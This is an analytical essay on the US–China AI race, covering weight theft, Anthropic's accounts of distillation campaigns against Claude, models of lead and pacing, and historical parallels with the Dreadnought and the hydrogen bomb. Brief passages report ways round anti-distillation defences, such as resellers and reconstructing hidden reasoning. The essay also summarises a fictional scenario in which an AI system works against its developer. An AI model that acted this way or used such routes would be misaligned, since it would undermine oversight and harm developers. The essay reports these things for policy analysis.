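Distillation lets a follower skip some of the most expensive work. Hindustan Times reports that American developers use more than half of their computing power for reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024. When DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples written by its own strongest model, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%.

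### How well companies protect their weights

In 2024 RAND, the think tank where Ellsberg had worked, published a scale of five security levels for model weights. Each level describes the strongest attacker that the defences should stop:

1. amateurs
2. professional hackers making a modest effort
3. criminal gangs and the company's own insiders
4. routine operations by the most capable state hackers
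5. the same hackers' top-priority operations

The Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank, judges that well-resourced, state-backed attackers can steal weights today and that AI companies can't prevent it. That would put the companies below level 4. Outsiders can hardly check this, because companies have good reason not to disclose their weaknesses.

The best-known prosecution for stealing AI secrets concerned methods. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied thousands of pages about Google's AI chips and data-centre software while he was setting up an AI company in China. Defences against outside hackers would not have stopped him, because he had legitimate access to Google's network. The physicist Klaus Fuchs, who passed the design of the American atomic bomb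 to the Soviet Union, likewise had legitimate access to Los Alamos.

The conviction came more than two years after the copying, too late to protect whatever advantage the files gave Google. The number of prosecutions is also a poor measure of how common theft is, because copying a file leaves the original in place and the owner may never notice.

### The campaigns against Claude

Much of the detailed evidence on distillation comes from Anthropic, which is also the injured party. In February 2026 Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax generated more than 13 million of them, and its targets included agentic coding, in which a model works on software by itself. When Anthropic released a new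 model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

In June Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). Punto Informatico's *Anthropic vs Alibaba* notes that Alibaba did not obtain Claude's source code, weights or training data.

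In September Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described much larger campaigns and accused seven Chinese laboratories. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives its figures for four of them:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July |
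| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | over 3.4 million | June to July |

Alibaba's total averages about 1.6 million exchanges a day. DeepSeek's daily rate was more than half that, but its count covers only two weeks. The Alibaba figure covers some of the same period as the one from June, so the two can't be added.

According to Anthropic, Alibaba made Claude write out its reasoning before answering by attaching the same instruction to every request, then used that reasoning to train three generations of its Qwen models. Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, and Moonshot's customers saw Claude's answers as if Moonshot's Kimi had written them.

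Two days before Anthropic's September report, the FBI and two other American agencies named six Chinese companies that they said had been mining American models since 2024, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026). Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry replied that the American officials' accusations have no basis in fact or law. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress, Tom's Hardware reports. The laboratories could be right even if Anthropic's counts are accurate, because a company may collect millions of answers and still owe most of its progress to its own work.

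Anthropic has an interest in making distillation look important. AI Under Heaven notes that the company wants Congress to make industrial-scale distillation illegal. Anthropic also campaigns for tighter controls on chips for China. Anthropic's counts measure how much the Chinese companies took, but not how much their models improved as a result.

### What the new defences achieve

On 12 October Anthropic said that people distilling Claude were now extracting 90% to 99% less of its reasoning, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* quotes the company's view that transcripts of this reasoning are the most valuable data for anyone copying the model.

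On its newest models, Anthropic encrypts the reasoning and lets only the account that created it, or a linked account, read it back. It also uses software to look for attempts to extract the reasoning and for groups of accounts that behave alike. Anthropic has closed tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after a campaign began, and it now charges for some of the requests it blocks. According to ChinaTalk, OpenAI reports that testers it asked to recover hidden reasoning now succeed less than 1% of the time, down from 54%.

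Anthropic says it has cut distillation attacks by 90 to 99%, but KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* points out that nobody has independently audited the figure and that it covers only Anthropic's own platform, so distillers may have moved to other suppliers. Even a cut of that size could leave a lot of data. If the cut applied equally to Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, between 1.5 and 15 million would remain. DeepSeek needed only 800,000 examples to improve its small model, although matching a frontier model takes far more.

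ChinaTalk describes several ways round the defences. Chinese resellers offer access to Claude through foreign intermediaries, and some sell their customers' prompts and Claude's answers as training data. A model can also learn to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. In coding, where ChinaTalk thinks Chinese developers have relied most on following the leader, many of Claude's actions stay visible because the tools run on the customer's computer.

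The defences may also cost Anthropic 5% to 7% of its revenue, according to Hindustan Times. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* adds that the filters reject some legitimate requests and that Anthropic doesn't know how long they will hold.

### How much of the lead copying recovers

ChinaTalk relies on an IFP estimate of what distillation is worth to Chinese developers. The estimate has three steps:

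1. The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad.
2. Judging by how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, that advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months.
3. Distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months. IFP based this on scarce evidence, including DeepSeek's distillation experiments with R1.

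That leaves a lead of 6.5 months, close to the measured gap. The match is encouraging, but anything else that helps Chinese developers, such as their own efficient methods, would also narrow the gap and could be mistaken for distillation.

Converting computing power into months is the most doubtful step. The formula used above for a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power also works for one with a sixteenth. It assumes that ideas spread instantly, so the last column shows what distillation and other kinds of drafting would have to account for.

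| Efficiency gain per year | Lead from 16 times the computing power | Left to explain if the gap is 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 12.3 months | 5.8 months |
| 10 times | 8.5 months | 2.0 months |
| 60 times | 5.8 months | nothing |

IFP's 13 months fits the slowest of these rates. At Ho's best guess of a tenfold gain a year, distillation would matter much less.

Other estimates of the American lead, and of how much distillation reduces it, vary too. In a report on automated AI research, IFP puts the American advantage in computing power at about 10 times and the present lead at about eight months. It cites an American industry estimate that stopping distillation would add roughly seven more. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold advantage in computing power with a lead of one to two years. Hindustan Times reports that Saif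 Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft thinks the gap could almost double without distillation. ChinaTalk tentatively puts the value of drafting as a whole at somewhat more than 6.5 months, because distillation is only one part of it.

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes two kinds of gap. Most estimates measure how long ago American models were as good as Chinese models are now, whereas a lead is how long Chinese models will take to reach the current American level. The two are equal only if the follower takes as long to cover that distance as the leader did, and a follower that depends on copying may take longer once there is less to copy.

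### If the leader slows down

ChinaTalk concludes that restraint would shrink the United States' lead by less than most people expect. If learning from American models speeds Chinese developers up by six months, and American companies hold each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese developers lose about six months of new models to learn from. The gap between the best models on each side may therefore hardly change.

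The distillation campaigns give this some support. MiniMax's switch within a day shows how closely a copier can follow a leader's releases. All seven laboratories in Anthropic's September report targeted generally available models rather than the more restricted Mythos, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. Zhipu tried to extract cyber skills from the better-protected Fable, then gave up and turned to an older model, Infobae reports. But a leader can hold a model back without slowing its development of new ones.

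For pacing, the earlier formula for how long a lead lasts needs a change to allow for copying. Take IFP's figures, and suppose that copying always halves the distance between the leader and the position that the follower's own resources would give it. Those resources alone would put it 13 months behind, and copying reduces this to 6.5. The follower can draw level only when its own resources would have brought it level anyway. If the leader drops to a fraction s of its old speed, that takes

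T = 13 / (1 − s)

months. At half speed the leader stays in front for 26 months, and if it stops completely, for 13. The original formula with a lead of 6.5 months gives only 13 and 6.5. If computing power alone is worth 8.5 months, as Ho's best guess implies, half speed gives 17 months.

Better defences against distillation would immediately lengthen the lead, but in this simple model they wouldn't change how long a slower leader stays in front, which depends on the follower's own resources.

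ChinaTalk adds that each step up in capability takes a multiple of the computing power the last one took, so giving up computing power shortens a lead by less than one might expect. On IFP's figures, a 16-fold advantage is four doublings, and each doubling is worth 3.25 months. If American laboratories permanently gave up half of their computing power, their lead from computing power would fall from 13 months to 9.75.

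Chinese developers' own research counts against this argument, because it would continue whatever pace American companies chose. Hindustan Times reports that more than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, judging by papers at the main AI conference. Chinese developers also have access to good chips. According to IFP, the White House says that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on advanced Nvidia chips rented through cloud services in Thailand.

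Some Chinese companies may also stop copying by choice. AI Under Heaven reports that Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, has forbidden its AI division to distil other companies' models. According to one account, he did so for fear of the White House. According to another, he argued that distillation can at best keep closing the gap and is unlikely to put ByteDance ahead. If more companies follow his example, they may fall further behind at first, but an American slowdown will slow them less.

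Stolen weights are a more serious problem for the argument, because one theft could erase the whole gap at once and could include models the leader has withheld. Punto Informatico reports that the White House suspects China has had access to Mythos.

### Guarding the lead or outrunning the thieves

A leader that fears copying could try to move so fast that every copy is soon out of date. This is inefficient against distillation, because each new model also gives the follower a better model to distill from. If copying halves the gap, as IFP's figures suggest, two extra months of progress add only one month to the lead.

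Moving faster helps even less against the theft of weights. It makes a stolen model lose its value sooner, but it doesn't make theft less likely, and a company in a hurry may neglect security. The thief can also use a stolen model to improve its own. IFP expects foreign governments to prioritize stealing a model that can automate AI research, since they could use it to train its successors themselves.

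The alternative is to guard the weights better. RAND estimates that a highly secure data centre for running models would cost $37–50 million as a proof of concept and $277–345 million in a larger version, according to IFP. Big technology companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, so these sums are small for them, although securing the much larger sites where they train models would cost more. Delay is probably a bigger drawback than the expense. Under strict security, fewer researchers can work with the weights, they have to use isolated machines, and new staff and software have to pass checks first.

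Suppose these security rules slow the leader by 10%, or 1.2 months of progress a year, and a theft would wipe out a lead of 6.5 months. The rules then increase the leader's expected lead if they lower the yearly chance of theft by more than about 18 percentage points. If the follower would have copied half of the leader's progress anyway, the threshold is about nine points.

A leader that intends to pace itself has already accepted some delay, so the slowdown from strict security matters less to it than to a leader that is racing. IFP proposes that the government build a prototype of a highly secure data centre, to which companies could transfer their most sensitive weights if necessary. Companies could then put off most of the slowdown until they moved the weights, but moving them would not undo an earlier theft.

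## A shrinking lead as a reason to hurry

Copying, theft and a follower's own faster growth can all wear a lead away. A leader that sees this happening may decide to use its lead while it still has one. The reasoning is:

1. The lead is shrinking.
2. Whoever is ahead when AI reaches some threshold gains a lasting benefit, such as military dominance.
3. The faster the leader moves, the more likely it is to be ahead at that point.
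4. So the leader should hurry.

The conclusion also requires that the benefit of hurrying outweigh the danger it adds. A leader can reach this conclusion while judging its rivals accurately, so better intelligence about them would not necessarily make the leader hurry less.

### Preventive war

The argument resembles the theory of preventive war, in which a state attacks a rising rival now because it expects to be weaker later. Before the First World War, for example, German generals expected Russia to complete a large army expansion by 1917 and preferred to fight before then. American officials faced a similar argument in the hydrogen bomb debate of 1949–50. In *Causes of War* (1999), the political scientist Stephen Van Evera distinguished windows of opportunity, when a chance to attack is fading, from windows of vulnerability, when a state's defences are weakening relative to its rival's.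 He also argued that misperceptions of power cause more wars than the actual balance of power does.

War destroys things that both sides want, so a rising state and a declining one should prefer a bargain. James Fearon explained in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that they may still fail to reach one because nothing will hold the rising state to a promise not to exploit its future strength. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) traced several kinds of conflict to large, rapid shifts in power.

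A small example shows the mechanism. Two states divide a prize worth 1 this year and 1 next year. The declining state would win a war with probability 0.8 this year but only 0.3 next year. The winner keeps the prize from then on, and war costs each side 0.1. Fighting now is worth 2 × 0.8 − 0.1, or 1.5, to the declining state. To keep the peace, its rival could hand over this year's whole prize. But next year the rival could expect 0.6 from a war, so it would give up no more than 0.4 of that year's prize. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.4 to the declining state, so it attacks.

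A leader in AI that hurries isn't attacking anyone, which changes the argument in two ways. A successful preventive war stops the rival's growth, but a faster AI programme leaves the rival free to keep growing and may give it more to copy. The leader's haste also puts the follower under time pressure, because the follower may lose its last chance to resist once the leader crosses the threshold. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, count preventive war among the risks of a race, particularly if the state in front can't credibly promise not to use its AI for domination. Fearon's problem applies here too, with the leader as the rising state.

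Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give reasons to doubt such a war would happen. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless. But they think a state might take the risk if its rival's AI were visibly improving itself.

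### How AI writers have used the argument

In *The free world must prevail*, part of Situational Awareness (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made an influential case for protecting the American lead. He compared a lead of one to three years in superintelligence to the American advantage in the 1991 Gulf War, when a coalition with better technology destroyed Iraq's army in 100 hours of ground fighting and lost 292 troops. He thought a lead of only months could be decisive in an intelligence explosion, when AI systems rapidly build better AI systems. He expected American laboratories' better algorithms to give them a comfortable lead, but warned that China would steal the algorithms unless the laboratories tightened their security very soon.

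He wants the United States to keep its lead mainly by guarding its secrets, and he would "cash in" part of a long lead for safety, perhaps by delaying for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion. He thinks a lead of two years would allow this, so he agrees with the argument for a single leader that a long lead is a reason for care. But if the lead is only two months, he expects the United States to race "no holds barred".

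More than two years later, China has not caught up. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a blogger's review of his forecasts, finds him more convincing on computing power and energy than on politics. It adds that research on deceptive AI behaviour has weakened his optimism about safety, and that looser export controls are not the security response he expected.

The fear of losing a lead is central to the plot of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in 2025. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, finds signs that its most capable system, Agent-4, is working against it. The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4, but a Chinese company, DeepCent, is two months behind, and a pause "could hand the AI lead to China". In the ending where OpenBrain keeps racing, AI systems kill almost everyone in 2030.

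OpenBrain's lead is not shrinking at that point in the scenario. AI makes OpenBrain's research 25 times as fast and DeepCent's only 10 times as fast, and the gap is expected to widen. OpenBrain would lose its lead only if it gave up its best system. China is not the only source of pressure. According to a summary of *AI 2027*, the people who make the decision also stand to lose a lot of power if they slow down.

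In the other ending of *AI 2027*, a committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain replaces Agent-4, a dangerous system that sped up research 70-fold, with a more transparent one that speeds it up 20-fold. As DeepCent closes in, OpenBrain protects its lead with more computing power instead of returning to Agent-4. The president merges the computing power of five other American companies into OpenBrain, raising its share of the world total from 20% to 50%.

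The AI Futures Project has since changed its picture of the race and its emphasis. Its *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives OpenBrain two strong American competitors, each only a month behind. The group's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a recommendation rather than a forecast like *AI 2027*. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a co-author of *AI 2027*, calls joint regulation with China the linchpin of the plan, because the US government has no control over events while the race continues. *AI 2027* had already said that slowing down was the better choice.

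Like Aschenbrenner, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) accepts that a lead is valuable and may vanish. It argues that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they act now, and that the opportunity may not last. But its main remedy is to slow the follower through tighter chip controls and measures against distillation. It also proposes faster adoption of AI in democracies, and warns that neck-and-neck competition would push companies to release models without prudent safety measures.

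### A worked example

Suppose the leader is 9 units of capability ahead of its rival and 12 units from the threshold. The leader advances 1 unit a month and the rival 1.5. The rival needs six months to cover 9 units, so the lead is six months.

At this pace the leader reaches the threshold in month 12. The rival has covered 18 of its 21 units by then, so the leader arrives 3 units, or two months, ahead. If the leader drops to half speed, the gap closes by 1 unit a month and the rival catches up after nine months, when the leader is still 7.5 units short of the threshold.

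Now suppose the rival copies half of its progress from the leader, and that this half slows in proportion to the leader. With the leader at half speed, the rival advances 0.75 units a month by its own work and 0.375 by copying. The gap closes by 0.625 units a month, so the rival overtakes the leader after 14.4 months. The leader still loses, because it needs 24 months to reach the threshold.

| Share of the rival's progress that it copies | If the leader halves its speed | Slowest pace at which the leader is not beaten to the threshold |
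|---|---|---|
| None | The rival overtakes after 9 months | 86% of full speed |
| Half | The rival overtakes after 14.4 months | 75% of full speed |
| All | The leader arrives 3 units ahead, in month 24 | Any |

A rival that can only copy never overtakes the leader, however slowly the leader moves. Copying also reduces what the leader gains by hurrying. A leader that speeds up by 25% arrives 6.6 units ahead of a rival that copies nothing and 4.8 units ahead of one that copies half. Against a rival that only copies, its lead stays at 3 units, so it gains only an earlier arrival from the extra risk.

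The leader in this example would arrive first without hurrying. Under this argument, it has reason not to slow down much, but it has reason to speed up only if it needs a bigger margin or is unsure of its estimates. It might well be unsure, since a rival advancing 1.75 units a month would arrive at the same time.

The distance to the threshold also matters. If the threshold were 24 units away and the rival copied nothing, the leader would have to go at least 9% faster to get there first. The case for hurrying is therefore strongest when a small change in speed would decide who arrives first, but a real leader could hardly know whether it was in that situation.

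### Whether the lead is shrinking

The American lead over China has averaged about seven months and has not steadily declined. Anthropic itself cites an analysis in which Huawei produces only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, which fits poorly with a lead that is about to disappear. Among American companies, the lead lasts for weeks and changes often, so a leader there has more reason to expect to be overtaken, but also less reason to think it will be ahead when the threshold is reached.

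A lead can also stay the same in months while the gap in capability grows. Epoch AI's index has recently risen by 14 points a year, so a follower seven months behind trails by about 8 points. If that rate doubled, the same seven-month lag would be about 16 points.

Automated AI research could bring such an acceleration. Suppose that crossing the threshold in the example makes any developer ten times faster. The leader crosses in month 12, when the rival is 3 units behind. By the time the rival crosses in month 14, the gap has grown to 20 units. But the rival then becomes ten times faster too, and is again 1.5 times as fast as the leader. It catches up in month 18, as it would have without the acceleration.

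Automation therefore widens a lead permanently only if it also makes the leader develop AI faster than its rival, or if the leader uses its temporary advantage to hold the rival back. More computing power could make the leader faster, because automated AI researchers run on chips. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain widens its lead over DeepCent because it has twice the computing power. Anthropic likewise expects a lead in computing power to become a lasting lead in AI, since more chips allow more experiments and AI models will do more of the research. This claim supports the chip controls that Anthropic wants, and the company doesn't offer any measurement of how far automation has widened a lead.

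Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, however, cite an argument by Miles Brundage and Grace Werner that extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, which makes advancing the frontier harder than catching up, unless AI finds efficiency gains that escape this limit. Rendall and colleagues think that AI coding tools may already have started the feedback loop. If so, the loop has not visibly widened the gap between the United States and China, though its effect might be hard to see while automation is at an early stage and copying continues.

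If automation does favour the leader, "use it or lose it" applies only until research is automated. Until then, the leader has a reason to hurry towards the point at which its lead starts to grow. After that, the lead grows by itself, and a delay gives up only part of an increasing advantage. A leader that already expects its lead to grow, as OpenBrain does, should not hurry for fear that it is shrinking.

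### What arriving first is worth

The strongest version of the lasting benefit is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, enough superiority for complete world domination. Many who favour racing have something weaker in mind. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes instead of "robust military superiority". Such superiority might be useful but temporary, which would give a leader less reason to accept a large risk for it.

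Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that being first would be enough for domination. They suggest that a state with AI at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but not one at level 29. Military strength also depends on large numbers of weapons, which take time to build even with better designs. Meanwhile, the follower could steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres. Fearon also doubts that AI would cancel out an opponent's nuclear weapons, though his work on preventive war might seem to support the argument for haste. According to Rendall and colleagues, he thinks countermeasures could thwart even a superintelligence.

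The leader in the example arrives only 3 units ahead, so Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's objection applies to it unless the intelligence explosion quickly widens the gap. Even then, they argue, an advantage is decisive for a state only if the state controls the AI that provides it, and development fast enough to turn a two-month lead into dominance could also make losing control more likely.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the disagreement as a game between two states. In the version that supports racing, each state gets a payoff of 3 if neither races and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing is then better whatever the other state does. They lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because dominance is doubtful, and the payoff when both race from 2 to 1, because of the danger. With these payoffs, a state gains nothing by racing if its rival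 holds back.

The numbers are illustrative, and the result depends on lowering the 4 all the way to 3. At 3.5, a state would still gain by racing alone. Even in the revised game, a state that is certain its rival will race gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such certainty is unrealistic, because a state's own restraint makes its rival less likely to race. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival will race no matter what. Their argument weakens the claim that arriving first brings lasting dominance but, as they acknowledge, doesn't refute it.

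### Hurrying or spending the lead

A shrinking lead is equally a reason to use it for safety now. If the leader will lose its advantage anyway, it can use the remaining time to be careful while only it has the most dangerous systems. Once the rival catches up, the leader's caution no longer limits how far the frontier advances.

In Roussel and colleagues' model, a wider gap makes the leading state more willing to pause, which gives some support to the idea that a shrinking lead is a reason to hurry. The table shows how bad a catastrophe must be, compared with the value of a safe victory, before the leading state would pause while its rival raced. The figures are calculated from the model's formulas, assuming little uncertainty about the technology.

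| Capability gap | If the loser gets nothing | If a safe loss is worth 30% of a safe victory |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.4 times | 0.6 times |
| 0.1 | 4.3 times | 2.7 times |
| 0 | 8.9 times | 5.9 times |

A leader that thinks a catastrophe would be three times as bad as a victory is good would pause with a gap of 0.2, but if the gap shrank to 0.1, it would pause only if losing were not too bad. Since the model includes only one decision, it can't show whether a leader should pause now or save its advantage for later.

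Whether a shrinking lead is a reason to hurry depends mainly on whether a lasting benefit is within reach. If there is none, or if the rival will get there first anyway, the leader gains little by saving its lead and should use it early. Otherwise, it can stop only for the time by which it would beat its rival to the threshold. In the worked example, that is just under two months, or just under four if the rival copies half of the leader's progress. The leader can stop at any point along the way.

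The best time for a leader to use its lead depends on what it wants the time for. Some technical safety work is more useful late, when researchers can study models closer to the dangerous ones. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that laws and international agreements take a long time regardless of which models exist, so a leader that wants them has to start early.

IFP proposes that if automated AI research passes a defined threshold of risk, policy would encourage companies to move computing power and talent to safety work or to wider use of existing AI. This avoids slowing down before the danger is clear. But companies would reach the threshold just when a leader might believe that a few more weeks would make its advantage permanent, so the commitment would have to be binding before then. This is the commitment problem Fearon described, except that here the leader has to keep a promise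 to itself.

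## Leaders who undercut their own lead: HMS Dreadnought and the hydrogen bomb

A leader can also lose its advantage by introducing a technology that devalues the stock in which it was ahead. It may do this because it fears that someone else will do so first. Britain did it in 1906 with the battleship HMS Dreadnought, and the United States did it in 1952 with the hydrogen bomb. Both had large leads in the older weapons and did not wait for a rival to act.

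Arrow's argument about monopolists points the other way, since a leader that replaces its own product gains only the difference. Going first makes sense only if a rival might otherwise do it. Suppose the leader's margin in the old technology is worth M, and the new technology wipes it out whoever introduces it. By going first, the leader gains a head start worth H. If a rival goes first, the leader loses M and also suffers a loss of F until it has caught up. If the leader waits, the chance that a rival goes first is p. Going first is better when

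p > (M − H) / (M + F).

With M at 10 and H at 3, a leader should go first if p is above 35% when it would take a long time to catch up (F = 10), but only if p is above 70% when it could catch up at once (F = 0). The formula makes going first look better than it is, because it leaves out the value of keeping the old margin for a few more years and the chance that the leader's own move will bring its rivals in sooner.

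### Britain's battleships

From 1889, British policy was to keep a battle fleet at least as large as the next two combined. By the end of 1905, Britain had roughly 45 battleships completed since 1892, and Germany had 18.

For much of the nineteenth century, the Royal Navy had kept its lead by letting others innovate first. In 1858 Baldwin Walker, who ran its ship design, advised that it was not in the interest of a country with such a large fleet to make any important change until a foreign power forced it to. France began the first ocean-going ironclad, La Gloire, that same year. Britain replied with the larger and faster Warrior, and then outbuilt France. British shipyards could catch up so quickly that the navy lost little by letting France go first.

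John Fisher dropped this policy after becoming First Sea Lord, the navy's professional head, in October 1904. A typical battleship of the 1890s had four 12-inch guns and six to 18 smaller, quick-firing ones. Dreadnought had ten 12-inch guns, eight of which could fire to the same side, and could reach 21 knots, according to Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Sunday Battleship Blogging HMS Dreadnought* (2006). Work on the ship began in October 1905, and it entered service in December 1906. The navy concentrated so heavily on Dreadnought that two battleships of the older type, Lord Nelson and Agamemnon, were not ready until 1908.

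Fisher could point to similar plans abroad. In 1903 the Italian designer Vittorio Cuniberti published a proposal for a battleship with twelve 12-inch guns. The National Interest's *The First Real Battleship* reports that Japan began Satsuma in 1905 and planned to arm it with twelve 12-inch guns, but ran short of barrels and fitted only four, along with twelve 10-inch guns. It also reports that the United States began South Carolina, with eight 12-inch guns, in December 1906.

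Fisher had motives besides fear of foreign ships. Navy General Board, a naval history site, reports that in a policy summary of January 1907 he named cost effectiveness as the ship's main advantage. He had taken office while the government was demanding cuts in naval spending. He had also once been willing to let other countries have such ships. In January 1904 he hoped a private British yard would build one on speculation, because "all the world will bid for it". In 1907 that yard began a dreadnought for Brazil, three months before Germany started its first.

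### The race with Germany

Germany was already building up its fleet when Dreadnought appeared. Its naval law of 1898 provided for 19 battleships, and a second law in 1900 raised the number to 38. Dreadnought at first disrupted this programme. Germany began no new battleships between August 1905 and July 1907, while its designers worked on bigger ships. It also had to widen the Kiel Canal to let them through, which took until 1914. But in 1908 an amendment to the law set the building rate at four large ships a year until 1911.

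That acceleration led to the British naval scare of 1909. Ministers warned that Germany might have as many as 17 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912, counting battlecruisers, which were faster and had thinner armour. Germany turned out to have nine by then. The British government had planned to order four ships, but it ordered eight after a public campaign.

| | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Older battleships, end of 1905 | about 45 | 18 |
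| Dreadnought battleships, end of 1906 | 1 | 0 |
| Dreadnought battleships, August 1914 | about 20 | about 13 |
| The same with battlecruisers, August 1914 | about 29 | about 17 |

Britain's lead over Germany fell from about five to two in older battleships to about three to two in dreadnoughts. Some of that fall would have happened anyway, because Germany's 1900 navy law was already going to double the German fleet.

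### Did Britain throw away a lead?

Fisher's contemporaries and later historians have criticised him for cancelling Britain's advantage in older battleships, according to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online. Arthur Marder defended him in *From the Dreadnought to Scapa Flow* (1961). He thought other navies would soon have built ships like *Dreadnought*, so Britain gained by building one first.

From the 1970s, other historians questioned whether battleships were Fisher's main concern. Jon Sumida, in *In Defence of Naval Supremacy* (1989), stressed the shortage of money and argued that Fisher preferred the battlecruiser, which might do the work of both battleships and cruisers. Ross (2010), in *HMS Dreadnought (1906)*, also examines why Fisher started a revolution in battleships when he wanted battlecruisers. Nicholas Lambert went further in *Sir John Fisher's Naval Revolution* (1999), arguing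 that Fisher meant to defend Britain's own waters with submarines and torpedo boats and to send battlecruisers to protect the empire.

Matthew Seligmann thinks the revisionists played down Germany too much in favour of France, Russia and the budget. In *The Royal Navy and the German Threat 1901–1914* (2012), he argues that the Admiralty was worried about Germany years before Dreadnought, especially about fast German liners that could raid British trade in wartime. In his view, the battlecruiser was partly an answer to those liners.

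If Sumida and Lambert are right, Fisher gave up less than the table suggests, because he didn't think having many battleships would keep Britain safe. If Marder is right, he gave up a valuable lead that Britain was about to lose anyway.

Even on Marder's view, Britain might have done well to wait. Under its old policy, it would have begun its first such ship only when the Americans began South Carolina, in December 1906. Britain actually began Bellerophon, Dreadnought's successor, that same month, and it entered service in February 1909. South Carolina and its sister ship did not enter service until early 1910, so Britain would still have been first by almost a year. This estimate is a little generous, since Bellerophon's builders had learned from Dreadnought.

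Going first did give Britain more than that. When Germany's first dreadnought entered service in October 1909, Britain already had four dreadnoughts and three battlecruisers. Britain built each ship only slightly faster than Germany did, taking 26 months for Bellerophon compared with 27 for Nassau. Its advantage over Germany was that it could build more ships at once, and it would have kept that advantage if it had waited.

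### The decision to build the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, with a yield of 20 kilotons, on 29 August 1949, four years and six weeks after the first American test. The physicist Herbert York, who later ran an American weapons laboratory, recalls in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (York, 1975) that most American atomic scientists had predicted a gap of four or five years. The test shocked many officials, who had forgotten this estimate or never heard it. Holloway (1996) adds that the United States had very little information about Soviet progress. The bomb was late by the Soviet Union's own original plan, which was to finish it in 1947.

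The United States was still far ahead, with about 170 atomic bombs by the end of 1949, while the Soviet Union had a handful at most. But some scientists and politicians wanted a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, then known as the "Super". It would use an atomic bomb, which splits heavy atoms, to make hydrogen atoms fuse, and its builders could make it as powerful as they liked by adding more fuel. In October 1949 Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, called for a "quantum jump" as the way to stay ahead.

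The commission asked its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, about the hydrogen bomb. The committee judged that an imaginative and concerted effort had a better than even chance of success within five years, but none of the eight members present would endorse one (General Advisory Committee, 1949).

Six members, including Oppenheimer, said the United States should never build the weapon. They thought it far from certain that the Soviet Union would have one within a decade, and they did not believe an American programme would deter it. If the Soviet Union did use a hydrogen bomb, they wrote, the United States could do comparable damage in return with its large stock of atomic bombs.

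The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the bomb "an evil thing considered in any light". They proposed that the United States renounce it and invite other countries to make the same pledge. They thought the United States could probably detect a test by any country that broke the pledge, even without inspectors, and could then retaliate with atomic bombs if necessary.

The committee in effect proposed to extend the American lead in the existing technology rather than slow down generally. It wanted more uranium and plutonium, atomic weapons for the battlefield, and research on "boosting", which uses a little fusion fuel to make an atomic bomb more efficient.

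The commissioners divided three to two against the Super. President Truman then appointed a committee of three senior officials, which recommended going ahead. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1982 that the military chiefs had told Truman it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union to have such a weapon if the United States did not. In his account, the last meeting took seven minutes. Truman asked whether the Russians could do it, everyone nodded, and he said, "we have no choice." He announced the decision on 31 January 1950.

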